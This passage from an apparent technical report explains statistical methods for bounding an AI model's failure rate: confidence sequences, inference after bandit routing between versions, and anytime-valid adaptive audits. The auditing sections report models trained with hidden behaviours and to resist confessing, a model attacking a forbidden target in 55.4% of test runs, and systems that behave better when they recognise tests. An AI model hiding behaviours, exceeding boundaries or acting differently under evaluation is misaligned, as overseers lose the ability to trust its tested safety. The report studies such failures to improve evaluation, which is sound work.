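where v = n/4, α is the permitted error and ρ is a number chosen in advance that determines the sample size at which the margin is tightest relative to an ordinary interval. The choice does not need to be exact. With 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.0 standard errors at the chosen sample size and 3.6 at 100 times that size, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. (The standard error here assumes the largest possible variance.) To match the ordinary interval's width, the developer therefore needs about 2.3 to 3.4 times as much data.

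That is a moderate loss of precision in exchange for continuous monitoring, and Howard and colleagues report that one of their sequences stays less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals across five orders of magnitude of sample size. Hoeffding's inequality is much less precise when failures are rare, because it in effect assumes a variance of 1/4, the highest possible for outcomes between 0 and 1 (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023, *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*). If one interaction in 1,000 fails, the variance is about 0.001, which is 250 times smaller. After 10,000 interactions without a failure, a one-sided Hoeffding sequence tuned to that sample size still gives an upper bound of 1.4%, or 14 times the assistant's limit.

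Empirical-Bernstein sequences avoid this by estimating the variance from the data. The analyst predicts the outcome of each interaction beforehand, for example with the average so far, and adds up the squared errors. Howard and colleagues prove that the resulting interval is valid for any predictions that use only past data, and better predictions make it narrower. Like their Hoeffding sequence, it targets the running average. With no failures in n interactions, their explicit 95% formula gives an upper bound of about 14.9/n, which shrinks at the same rate as the rule of three's 3/n but is about five times as large.

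The betting sequences of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas are usually narrower still, though they target a constant conditional mean. Both betting and Hoeffding's method multiply a running quantity after each outcome. Hoeffding's method uses a cautious exponential factor, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that for every such factor, some simple bet multiplies the quantity by at least as much whatever the outcome. At 95% confidence and with a sample size chosen in advance, a suitable betting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's once there are 148 observations.

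For independent observations from one distribution, Shekhar and Ramdas prove a minimum width for any valid method and show that betting comes within a factor of two and a logarithmic term of it. For yes-or-no outcomes with a constant conditional mean, Ryu and Bhatt (2024), in *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies*, give a betting sequence whose computation per observation stays constant as the record grows.

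The table compares how many interactions without a failure each construction needs before its upper bound falls to 1 in 1,000.

| Construction | Target | Clean interactions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for a clean record | Running average | 2,996 |
| Bound with c = 1 | Running average | 4,740 |
| Betting on a low rate, always with half the wealth | Constant mean | 5,987 |
| Empirical Bernstein, explicit formula | Running average | About 14,900 |
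| Hoeffding, tuned to this sample size | Running average | About 1.9 million |

Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 million interactions even with a sample size planned in advance. Most of the figure in the last row therefore comes from ignoring the variance, and only a small part comes from repeated looks.

A developer can sometimes make the mean constant by design, which allows the use of a betting sequence. If the claim concerns the share of failures in a finished log, reviewers can draw interactions from it at random, so that each draw has the same chance of being a failure. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also give a version for draws without replacement, in which the log is fixed and only the order is random. Neither option is available for a system still in use, so the bounds on the running average are the safer choice there.

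*Confidence Horizons* also reviews asymptotic confidence sequences, which replace the exact guarantee with an approximation that improves as data accumulate. They are a poor match for the assistant because the approximation depends on a reasonable number of observed failures. If no failures have been observed, the estimated variance is zero, so a margin based on it alone would also be zero.

### What sequential evaluation saved in 2026

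Researchers have recently applied confidence sequences and related tests to the evaluation of AI models, mainly to reduce the number of test questions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of ways to construct confidence sequences. One of its experiments tested whether a reduced version of a small image classifier agreed with the original at least 90% of the time when both underwent matching internal changes. Establishing this took 64 runs with a betting sequence and 1,141 with a Hoeffding sequence. With a different reduction method and a 95% threshold, it took 342 and 9,849 runs, respectively.

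The Hoeffding sequence in this comparison was loose because it divides the permitted error among all possible sample sizes. But the advantage of betting should be larger for rarer failures, as the figures of roughly 6,000 and 1.9 million for the assistant suggest. The betting sequence could also have been tighter, because Asiaee capped the stake at 0.5. With that cap, even a clean record needs 62 runs to establish 90% agreement, compared with only 30 under the bound for a clean record.

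Other work ranks models and reduces the evaluation needed by dropping models whose position is already clear. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used results for 395 language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Deciding which models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation, since most models were far from the boundary. Among only the twenty highest-scoring models, the same decision took 31%. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, improved on this method using pools of 15 models on six benchmarks. They identified the top five with 41.3–46.5% fewer questions on average by concentrating the bets on the pairs of models most likely to be in the wrong order. When they also chose which models answered each question, they used 35.5–38.4% fewer model queries than the earlier method with its own rule for dropping models.

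These savings depend on how far the models are from the boundary. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns that testing models close to the boundary may require almost all the questions. The assistant's developer faces the same difficulty when the assistant's risk is near the limit.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated tests in which the evaluator picks each question using predictions from older models' results. No selection rule was best in every setting, and picking questions uniformly at random was often competitive. In one experiment, a rule that concentrated on the seemingly most informative questions made the betting sequence much slower. Questions that are unlikely to be selected receive large weights, which forces the gambler to make small bets, just as a 1% floor on audit probabilities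 does for the assistant.

Hsu and Shekhar's experiments also stopped when the interval was between 5 and 15 percentage points wide, which is at least fifty times the assistant's limit and far too wide for a safety claim. The questions in all these evaluations came from a fixed set or distribution, so the evaluators did not have to account for users who change their questions in response to earlier answers.

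## Comparing model versions after bandit allocation

A developer who wants to claim that version B is safer than version A often has far more data on one of them, because a router sent more traffic to whichever was doing better. Three bandit algorithms are common in such routers. Epsilon-greedy sends most interactions to the version with the best record so far and a small fixed share to versions picked at random. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each version's average score and picks the version with the highest total. The bonus is larger for versions with less data. Thompson sampling draws a score for each version from a probability distribution based on its record and picks the version with the highest draw.

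As explained earlier, all three can bias the plain averages. The ordinary interval for a difference also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and after bandit allocation they may not, however much data the developer collects.

### Why near ties are the hard case

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with two identical options. The first half of the experiment splits traffic evenly, and the second half sends 90% of it to whichever option is ahead. Across many runs of the experiment, the first option therefore gets about 70% of all traffic in half of the runs and about 30% in the other half. A longer experiment does not change this, because only luck decides which option is ahead. If one option were better, a long enough first half would nearly always identify it, and the final split would be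 predictable.

Each interaction adds some variance to the estimate, and the bell curve depends on the total being nearly the same in every repetition. In this example, inverse-probability weighting removes the bias, but the variance of the weighted estimate is almost four times as large when the option falls behind as when it gets ahead. Half the time the estimate comes from a narrow bell curve, and half the time from one almost twice as wide. The mixture has heavier tails than a single bell curve.

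Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020), in *Inference for Batched Bandits*, prove that when two options tie, the ordinary estimate of the difference is not normally distributed under standard versions of all three algorithms. Exact ties are rare in practice, but for any amount of data, there is some small true difference at which the normal distribution is still a poor approximation.

Differences between safe assistants are usually small in this sense. Suppose version A fails 0.9 times per 1,000 interactions and version B fails 0.6 times. B fails a third less often, but the difference doesn't reach one standard error until each version has handled about 17,000 interactions. Until well after that point, a router that reacts to failures is responding mostly to noise.

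### Routers whose split settles down

One remedy is to choose an algorithm that produces a predictable split. Lai and Wei identified the relevant condition, called stability, in 1982. An algorithm is stable if, for each version a, there is a non-random number n*_a such that

n_a / n*_a → 1 and n*_a → ∞ as the total number of interactions T grows,

where n_a is the number of interactions that version a receives. Under this condition, ordinary intervals become accurate in long experiments, even though the router reacts to results.

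In *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, Praharaj and Khamaru (2025) prove that nine UCB-style algorithms are unstable when the options are identical. They also ran 5,000 simulations of each algorithm, each with two identical options and 10,000 rounds. For every algorithm, the ordinary confidence interval contained the true mean substantially less often than its stated rate.

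The size of the bonus explains the difference between stable and unstable algorithms. The classic algorithm, UCB-1, has been proved stable and uses a bonus of sqrt(2 ln T / n_a). The best-known unstable algorithm, MOSS, uses sqrt(ln(T/(K n_a)) / n_a) for K versions and sets the bonus to zero once a version has received its equal share of T. Suppose two versions have each received 2,500 of a planned 10,000 interactions (n_a = 2,500 and T = 10,000). The UCB-1 bonus is then 4.3 standard errors of the average, and the MOSS bonus is 0.8. Under UCB-1, a version that had an unlucky start soon has a bonus large enough for the algorithm to select it again, so the split returns to about half each. The MOSS bonus is too small to do this reliably.

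The proof is by contradiction. If an algorithm with such a small bonus did settle on an even split, there would still be a fixed chance that one of two identical versions received all the traffic after the first quarter of the experiment, which would make the split uneven.

In the worst case, the reward lost by trying inferior versions grows like sqrt(KT ln T) under UCB-1, which is stable, but only like sqrt(KT) under MOSS, which is not. Praharaj and Khamaru leave open whether an algorithm of this type can be stable and still achieve the lower rate. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) make a similar trade in *Stable Thompson Sampling*. They widen the distribution from which the algorithm draws its scores by a logarithmic factor, which keeps versions with unlucky results in use but also increases the loss by a logarithmic factor.

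Stability matters more when the developer models failures with several features, such as the topic and language of a request. For a linear model with d unknown coefficients and T interactions, intervals that must remain valid under any adaptive allocation can be wider than ordinary ones by a factor of order sqrt(d ln T) in the worst case. With 10 coefficients and a million interactions, that factor is about 12, ignoring constants, and offsetting it would take roughly 140 times as much data. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) presents a stable algorithm for linear bandits that avoids this factor and keeps losses close to the lowest possible. *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (2025) proves that a linear form of UCB is stable in an idealised setting. The widening is much smaller when the developer estimates a separate failure rate for each of a few versions,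 because each version's outcomes form their own sequence.

### A three-week log

A developer who already has the data can't change the algorithm that collected it, but may have recorded the logging probabilities. Suppose the router uses Thompson sampling on user ratings and updates its probabilities once a week. Harmful answers tend to lower ratings, but version B is less popular despite being safer, so the router gradually stops using it. The router handles 100,000 interactions each week, and reviewers label all of them correctly.

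| Week | Probability of B | Interactions with B | Failures of B | Interactions with A | Failures of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50,000 | 30 | 50,000 | 45 |
| 2 | 20% | 20,000 | 12 | 80,000 | 72 |
| 3 | 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 99,000 | 89 |

The developer can use inverse-probability weighting again, this time with the logging probabilities, to estimate how often B would have failed if it had handled all 300,000 interactions. The estimate is 30/0.5 + 12/0.2 + 1/0.01 = 60 + 60 + 100 = 220 failures, or 0.73 per 1,000. The same calculation for A gives 45/0.5 + 72/0.8 + 89/0.99, or about 270 failures (0.90 per 1,000). B's estimated rate is lower by 0.17 per 1,000, but the standard error of the difference is 0.35, so this is almost no evidence that B is safer.

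B's single failure in week 3 accounts for nearly half of its estimated total and almost all of the standard error. Without that failure, the results would have been more misleading, with an estimate of 0.40 per 1,000, a standard error of only 0.07, and an ordinary 95% upper limit of 0.51. If B's true rate is 0.6 per 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 interactions is 55%. With these logging probabilities, an upper limit calculated this way would fall below the true rate about 47% of the time, instead of 5%. When a failure like the one in week 3 happens to be absent, the standard error is also too small, because it is estimated from the observed failures.

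### Weights that steady the variance

Hadad and colleagues reduce the influence of weeks like the third. They first compute a score for each interaction,

Γ_t = m_t + (B_t / π_t)(Y_t − m_t),

where π_t is the probability of choosing B, B_t is 1 if the router chose B and 0 otherwise, and Y_t is 1 for a failure. The prediction m_t may use only past data, and setting it to zero gives the estimate above. They then take a weighted average,

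(sum of h_t Γ_t) / (sum of h_t), with h_t = sqrt(π_t).

The variance of a score is roughly proportional to 1/π_t. Multiplying the score by sqrt(π_t) multiplies its variance by π_t, so every interaction contributes about the same variance whatever the router did. This makes the total variance predictable, and the normal distribution becomes a good approximation in long experiments.

In the example, a failure of B now counts as 1.4 in week 1, 2.2 in week 2 and 10 in week 3, and B's weighted failures total 79.3. The weights h_t add up to about 125,400, so B's estimate is 0.63 per 1,000 with a standard error of 0.12. A's estimate remains 0.90, with a standard error of 0.06. The difference is 0.27 and its one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.05, which is just enough to support the claim that B is safer.

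The method requires recorded probabilities that do not fall towards zero too quickly, and its interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. Hadad and colleagues tested it in simulations with three options and up to 100,000 observations. The intervals had roughly the right coverage even when the worst option received only about 50 observations. That is reassuring for outcomes that vary with each observation, but 50 interactions would provide almost no information about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

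*Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2021) extends square-root weighting to more complex models, including logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. A developer could use this to test whether B is safer for requests on a particular topic. In simulations with two equally good options, unweighted 90% confidence regions covered the true values well below 90% of the time and did not improve with more data, but the weighted regions were reliable. The guarantees require a correct outcome model and selection probabilities bounded away from zero.

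### When the traffic changes from week to week

Square-root weights assume that each version's failure rate stays constant. In the example, weeks 1, 2 and 3 get 27%, 34% and 38% of the weight for A, but 56%, 36% and 8% for B. Suppose the versions are equally safe, and harder requests raise both failure rates from 0.6 to 1.2 per 1,000 in week 3. The weighted estimates would then centre on 0.83 for A and 0.65 for B. B would appear safer only because its estimate gives week 3 less weight.

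The batched estimator that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 avoids this by comparing the versions within each week. The developer divides each week's difference by its standard error, adds the results, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of weeks. In the example, the weekly results are 1.73, 1.31 and −0.11, so the combined statistic is 2.93/sqrt(3), or 1.69. This narrowly exceeds 1.64, the threshold for a one-sided 5% test. The test remains valid if both versions become riskier together, but it requires many observations of each version in every batch. B failed only once in week 3, so the bell curve is a poor approximation for that week.

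The same 2020 paper compared several tests in 100,000 simulated experiments with two equal options and 25 observations per batch. It measured type I error, the rate at which a test reports a difference when none exists. The ordinary test exceeded its stated rate of 5%, and so did the adaptively weighted test in small samples. The batched test was more reliable below about 300 total observations. Above 500, the weighted test also stayed within its stated rate and was slightly better at detecting real differences. A test with a finite-sample guarantee stayed within its stated rate, as designed, but had very low power. When the options' average reward drifted over time, only the batched test had a guarantee, and its error rate remained correct.

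### Betting on the difference

Off-policy confidence sequences apply the betting method from earlier sections to the weighted outcomes, so their guarantees are anytime-valid and do not rely on a normal approximation. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) developed them for a fixed routing rule and independent requests. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) allows the logging probabilities to change in response to past results.

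A simple bet shows how this works for two versions. Let D_t be 1/(1 − π_t) if A handles interaction t and fails, −1/π_t if B does, and 0 if the answer is safe. The average of D_t is A's failure rate minus B's, given the history. The gambler multiplies the wealth by

1 + b_t D_t

after each interaction, with a stake b_t between 0 and π_t. If B is never safer than A, the wealth is a supermartingale, so the usual threshold of 20 applies.

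A suitable stake for detecting that B fails two-thirds as often as A is π_t(1 − π_t)/(3 − π_t). In week 1, each failure of A multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each failure of B multiplies it by 0.8. After 45 failures of A and 30 of B, the wealth is 1.2^45 × 0.8^30, or about 4.5. Week 2 raises it to 11.5, and week 3 lowers it to 10.3. This is below the required 20, so the developer can't yet claim at 95% confidence that B is safer, although both approximate methods supported the claim. As with the earlier test of a risk limit, reaching 20 would show only that B was safer at some point, unless the developer assumes that the same version is safer throughout.

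Once the router has nearly abandoned a version, new data add little evidence to the comparison. When that version's probability is 1%, a failure of A multiplies the wealth by only 1.003. If the true rates are 0.9 and 0.6 per 1,000, a week at 1% adds on average about one twenty-seventh as much evidence, measured by the logarithm of wealth, as a week at 50%. With an even split throughout, the wealth would reach 20 after an average of about 149 failures, or 200,000 interactions. A conventional test planned in advance would need about 206,000 interactions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

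The same method can evaluate a routing rule that the developer hasn't deployed, such as one that sends all medical questions to B. Each interaction's weight is the new rule's probability of choosing the version that was used, divided by that version's logging probability. For any proposed average outcome v between 0 and 1, each interaction multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ_t(w_t R_t − v), where w_t is the weight, R_t is the outcome and λ_t is the stake. As before, the values of v not yet ruled out form the confidence sequence.

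Karampatziakis and colleagues use this for "gated deployment," in which a new rule replaces the current one only after the data show that it is better. They tested it on two classifiers of handwritten digits. The current classifier chose the labels, giving each of the ten digits at least a 1% probability, so no weight exceeded 100. After 657 examples, the log showed at 99% confidence that the new classifier was better. A direct comparison that deployed both took 440 examples. But the true gap was about 17 percentage points, far larger than any difference between versions that fail once in 1,000 interactions.

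Off-policy methods are impractical for evaluating an entirely new language model from an old model's answers. They would have to weight each logged answer by the new model's probability of writing exactly that answer divided by the old model's, and for long answers this ratio is usually extremely small or extremely large. The methods are useful when the router chooses among versions that already receive some traffic, but they don't work with ordinary UCB routers, which pick one version with certainty and so give the others zero probability.

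Waudby-Smith and colleagues assume that future requests and outcomes do not depend on which versions the router chose earlier. This assumption fails if users respond to A's refusals by rewording their requests. The sequence then still covers the average risk given the history that occurred, but not the average risk that would have resulted if B had served everyone from the start.

### Rerunning the router

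If the developer still has the router's code, they can simulate the distribution of results instead of assuming a bell curve. For each candidate failure rate for B, the developer simulates the whole deployment thousands of times with the real routing algorithm and checks whether the observed result would be unusual. The confidence interval consists of the rates for which it would not be unusual.

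Knowing the router's rule can lower the upper limit on a version's failure rate, as a case simple enough to solve without a computer shows. Suppose the router withdraws B at its third failure, which occurs on B's 8,000th interaction. If B's failure rate were above 0.79 per 1,000, B would have less than a 5% chance of lasting that long, so 0.79 is a 95% upper limit. An analyst who ignored the rule and used the usual formula would get a limit of 0.97 per 1,000.

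In a real deployment, the simulated results also depend on the other versions' unknown rates. Cho and colleagues (2025) handle this by simulating with estimates that are deliberately too favourable to the other options. They report intervals up to 50% narrower than those of existing methods, with the largest gains for options the algorithm had rarely chosen. The method requires more computation, and its guarantee is approximate. The simulation must also reproduce everything that influenced the split, including any times an engineer overrode the router.

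### Choosing a method

| Method | What the developer needs | When the result is valid | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval with a stable router | Proof of stability for that algorithm | Sample size fixed in advance | Approximate |
| Square-root weights | Recorded probabilities with a floor | Sample size fixed in advance | Approximate |
| Batched comparison | Large batches, random assignment within each | Number of batches fixed in advance | Approximate |
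| Simulation | The router's exact code and settings | End of the planned experiment | Approximate |
| Off-policy betting | Recorded probabilities above zero | Any time | Finite-sample |
| Separate confidence sequences | Labelled outcomes for each version | Any time | Finite-sample |

If the probabilities are unknown, or the router is an ordinary UCB algorithm, separate confidence sequences are the safest choice. They require no assumptions about how the router chose, but Hadad and colleagues found them conservative and often wide. With constants chosen in advance and a 2.5% error for each version, the previous section's bounds put B's rate below 0.89 per 1,000 and A's above 0.74 in the three-week log. These ranges overlap, so they do not show that B is safer. If the horizon was fixed and the code is available, simulation will probably be more informative.

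If the allocation probabilities are known and the horizon is fixed, the choice between square-root weights and batches depends on whether the traffic drifted. Both methods need enough failures for the normal approximation to be reasonable, which for the assistant means tens of thousands of interactions with each version. If the developer may stop early or continue after an inconclusive result, only the two finite-sample methods keep their error rate.

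For a safety case, off-policy betting is usually the best default, because its guarantee doesn't depend on having many failures. Its main weakness is that evidence accumulates slowly when one version receives little traffic. The developer can avoid this by reserving part of the traffic, say 20%, for an even random split that ignores past results, but half of the users in that split will receive the version that the router ranks lower.

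## Audits that search for failures

Red teams choose each test case based on how the system handled the previous ones. For example, a tester who gets a doubtful answer about medication doses will ask more questions about doses, then change the subject if those turn up no failures. This usually finds failures faster than random auditing. But nobody knows how likely the tester was to pick any particular case, so auditors can't calculate the weights they would use to correct for uneven sampling in a random audit.

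Without those weights, we can learn almost nothing about the average failure rate from the results. If 100 hand-picked prompts produce 30 harmful answers, the rate in ordinary traffic could be 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, depending on how often users send such prompts. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that finding zero failures on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, because the failures may all come from prompts that users send constantly but testers rarely try.

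An attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it can serve as an estimate only relative to a stated distribution of harmful goals, a definition of success and the conditions of the attack. Even then, it estimates how often those attacks work, not how often users experience failures.

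### The model's hypothesis and the auditor's hypothesis

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what such a search can test instead. One of their examples is a language model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the experts in 88% of them, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Zhou and colleagues set a threshold of 83%, and 11 categories fell below it.

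They define a failure mode as a subgroup of cases that makes up at least a share ε of the population and on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold q. In the example, ε is 5% and q is 0.83. (A single category is only 3.6% of the comparisons, but the two worst together are 7.1%, with an accuracy of 63%.) They then test two hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists, so every subgroup of size ε or more has an accuracy of at least q.
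- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases. Formally, by case m at the latest, every subgroup the auditor chooses has an accuracy below q.

Rejecting the model's hypothesis means the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means it has passed this particular audit.

The test of the model's hypothesis is an e-process, like the gambler's wealth in earlier sections, except that the gambler now bets on failure. Before each case, the auditor chooses a subgroup using anything in the history and draws a case from it at random. Suppose the gambler bets that the accuracy is 63%. A correct answer multiplies the wealth by 0.63/0.83, or 0.76, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.37/0.17, or 2.18. If the subgroup's accuracy is 83%, the average multiplier is 0.83 × 0.76 + 0.17 × 2.18 = 1, and if the accuracy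 is higher, the average is below 1. The bet can therefore be profitable on average only if the auditor chooses a subgroup whose accuracy is below the 83% threshold. If the auditor stays on the two worst categories, the wealth reaches 20 after about 26 cases on average.

The random draw is essential because an auditor who picks the hardest-looking case from a sound subgroup can make the wealth grow even though the model's hypothesis is true. Most red teams write their own prompts, so they can't meet this condition exactly. Zhou and colleagues advise them to describe the result in terms of the process that generated the prompts. A failure mode found this way may occur in real use at a rate below ε, and a result of no failures applies only to the population as the generator represents it.

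For the assistant, such a search can refute the safety claim quickly. If a subgroup makes up at least 5% of traffic and fails more than 2% of the time, the overall failure rate must exceed 0.05 × 0.02, which is the limit of 1 in 1,000. Suppose a subgroup of exactly that size fails 10% of the time and the rest of the traffic never fails. An auditor who already suspects that subgroup needs to audit about 36 of its cases on average to reject the claim, compared with about 740 cases drawn at random from all traffic.

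The search can't confirm the claim in the same way. Even if no subgroup of that size failed more than 2% of the time, the overall rate could still be as high as 2%, which is 20 times the limit.

### Why a pass has to wait for the budget

An audit can end in failure at any point, but it can't end in a pass before case m. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can confirm a pass earlier than that with a probability higher than its permitted error rate.

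To see why, take a budget of 40 cases and an auditor who will never find a failure mode. Suppose a test had a 50% chance of declaring a pass by case 30. A second auditor makes the same choices for the first 39 cases, then turns to a real failure mode and stays there. The second auditor's hypothesis is true, so declaring a pass would be an error. But the data up to case 30 have the same distribution for both auditors, so the test would make this error 50% of the time. A test that limits the chance of this error to 5% must also limit the chance of an early correct pass to 5%.

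Zhou and colleagues start a second e-process at case m to measure the evidence that accuracy is above the threshold. With a threshold of 83%, this e-process needs at least 17 consecutive correct answers to reach 20. With the assistant's threshold of 98%, it needs at least 149.

The meaning of a pass also depends on the budget. If the aim is to protect typical users, Zhou and colleagues suggest setting the budget to the number of attempts such a user might make. A pass with a budget of 40 would be poor evidence of safety against an attacker prepared to try 4,000 times.

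### When the two hypotheses become complements

The two hypotheses can't both be true, because an auditor can't find a failure mode that doesn't exist. The audit can therefore run both tests at the 5% level without a correction, and the chance of any false rejection is still at most 5%. Both hypotheses are false when a failure mode exists but the auditor misses it, and the audit may then pass a flawed system without making a false rejection.

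Zhou and colleagues prove that this gap closes as the budget grows without limit, provided the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent, meaning that the auditor eventually settles on subgroups below the threshold whenever a failure mode exists. Half of the proof follows directly from this definition. The other half does not require consistency, since an auditor who settles on a subgroup below the threshold has shown that one exists.

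Consistency is easy to achieve but guarantees little with a realistic number of cases. The simplest consistent auditor draws cases at random and fits a model that predicts where the system does badly. Suppose 5% of the assistant's traffic fails slightly more than 2% of the time and the rest never fails. In 40 random draws, this auditor would find no failures about 96% of the time. So even when an auditor satisfies the theorem's condition, a pass after 40 cases doesn't certify that the system is safe.

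### How a weak auditor passes a flawed system

The clinical pipeline shows how much the result depends on where the auditor looks. The table gives the approximate average number of cases the gambler needs to reach a wealth of 20 when betting on the true accuracy.

| Where the auditor draws cases | Accuracy there | Result | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two worst categories | 63% | Failure mode found | 26 |
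| All categories at random | 88% | Pass | 310 after the budget |
| Categories with near-perfect agreement | 97% | Pass | 30 after the budget |

Every row has the same pipeline, but the auditor who avoids its weak spots passes it ten times faster than the one who samples at random.

Zhou and colleagues saw the same problem in their experiments. The first simulated answers to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, by assigning a probability of a correct answer to each combination of subject and difficulty. Accuracy in chemistry was 25–40% in the version with the largest degradation, 60–77% in the one with the smallest, and 92–96% in a version with no failure mode. Accuracy in the other subjects stayed at or above the 85% threshold. Each setting had 100 replicates with at most 250 observations and a budget of 40.

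An auditor who knew the weak spot could reject the model's hypothesis after 15 to 25 observations. Auditors with a plan fixed in advance, such as sampling evenly across known subgroups, often missed the failure mode and passed the flawed system. An adaptive auditor did much better by retraining a small neural network after every label to predict where the system was weakest, then sampling there.

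The form of the bet also mattered. The most powerful version estimated the likely failure rate from past cases instead of fixing it in advance. It also divided the starting wealth among gamblers who began at different times, so that the auditor's early, uninformed guesses did not lose all of it.

When there was no failure mode, all the methods usually reported a pass. The better auditors needed substantially more observations to do so because they kept finding the system's relatively weak areas, where its margin over the threshold was small. A pass after few observations may therefore mean that the auditor searched poorly.

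On the clinical notes, Zhou and colleagues ran 40 replicates of up to 400 observations each, again with a budget of 40. The adaptive auditor was not given the weak categories in advance, but it came to sample them more often (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency was −0.84). Among auditors without that advance information, the same form of bet again had the highest power and needed the fewest labels.

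These results are encouraging for finding common, serious weaknesses. They are weaker evidence about human red teams, because all the auditors were automated, and about strict error limits, because the thresholds allowed errors in 15–17% of cases.

### What a report of a clean audit should disclose

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the absence of identified risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and that a red team's makeup, instructions, tools and number of attack rounds can all change what it finds. "Our red team found no failures" is therefore close to uninterpretable on its own. A report of that result should disclose at least the following.

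- **The target.** The report should give the smallest subgroup that counts, the threshold and the budget, all fixed before the first case. It should also say whether the cases came from real traffic or the testers wrote them.
- **The auditor.** This includes the testers' expertise, their instructions, their access to the system, and whether the production safeguards were on.
- **The effort.** Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. The report should give the number of separate campaigns, including any the developer abandoned.
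- **The auditor's record.** The report should say how often the same procedure finds a failure mode when there is one, and how often it reports one in an acceptable system.

The effect of attacker effort is easiest to read as a curve. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the share of harmful tasks on which an attack has succeeded after one strategy, two strategies and so on. It treats a task with no success as censored, meaning that the first success, if there is one, lies beyond the budget. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports robustness to adaptive attackers in a similar way, counting the model as robust at a given number of attempts only if all of them fail.

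How strongly a clean audit supports a safety claim depends on the auditor's record. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign finds a failure in a flawed system, and q₀ the probability that it reports one in an acceptable system. A clean campaign, meaning one that reports no failure, multiplies the odds that the system is flawed by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In Kaur's illustration, a clean campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 divides the odds by 9. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, it divides them by only 1.5, and five such campaigns lower the odds less than a single one with q₀ = 0.1. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that an auditor is good at telling safe systems from unsafe ones.

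### Testing the auditor with planted failures

A developer can measure both rates by planting failures. Engineers train copies of the assistant to fail on a subgroup of the smallest size the claim covers, mix them with acceptable copies, and give them all to the auditor without saying which is which. The auditor must use the same budget and tools as in the real audit.

Suppose the auditor finds the planted failure in 18 of 20 flawed copies and raises no false alarms on 20 acceptable ones. The observed detection rate is 90%, but its lower 95% confidence limit is only 72%. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 14%. Using these limits, a clean audit divides the odds of a flaw by about 3, rather than by 10 as it would using the observed rates. Showing with 95% confidence that the auditor detects at least 95% of such flaws would take 59 successes in 59 attempts.

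These figures apply only to failures like the planted ones. Software engineers have seeded programs with known bugs since the 1970s, and *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) notes that the method assumes planted faults are as hard to detect as real ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *AuditBench* that this assumption can fail badly for language models. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an automated investigator examine every model 16 times with each set of tools.

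With ordinary chat access, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the success rate reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. The tool helped modestly on models that had learned from example conversations, and made little difference when those models had also received stronger training against confessing. A developer should therefore plant failures in several ways and report the detection rate for each, because an auditor could do well on average and still miss failures planted in one of those ways. The false-alarm rate can't be measured on this benchmark, because the investigator always submits ten guesses and never reports that a model is clean.

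An older model with a known fault can also serve as a control. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and placed an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding test system. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden target, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs. Astra's zero rate is more informative because the same test exposed the behaviour in Sol. OpenAI still cautions that this result doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Kaur adds that the detection rate measured on a control will overstate the auditor's power against the system under audit if that system recognises tests and behaves better during them.

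## Keeping a guarantee while the model is updated

Developers often update their models, and evidence about one version may not apply to the next. The running bound on the average conditional risk stays valid through updates, but a long safe record from earlier versions can keep that average below the limit even when the new version's risk exceeds it, so a claim about the current version needs evidence from that version.

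### Dividing the error among versions

The simplest sound procedure is to treat every version as a new system. The developer freezes a version, collects fresh interactions with it, and tests it against the risk limit. The developer has to choose the version before collecting the data, because a version selected for doing well on particular interactions will look safer on them than it is.

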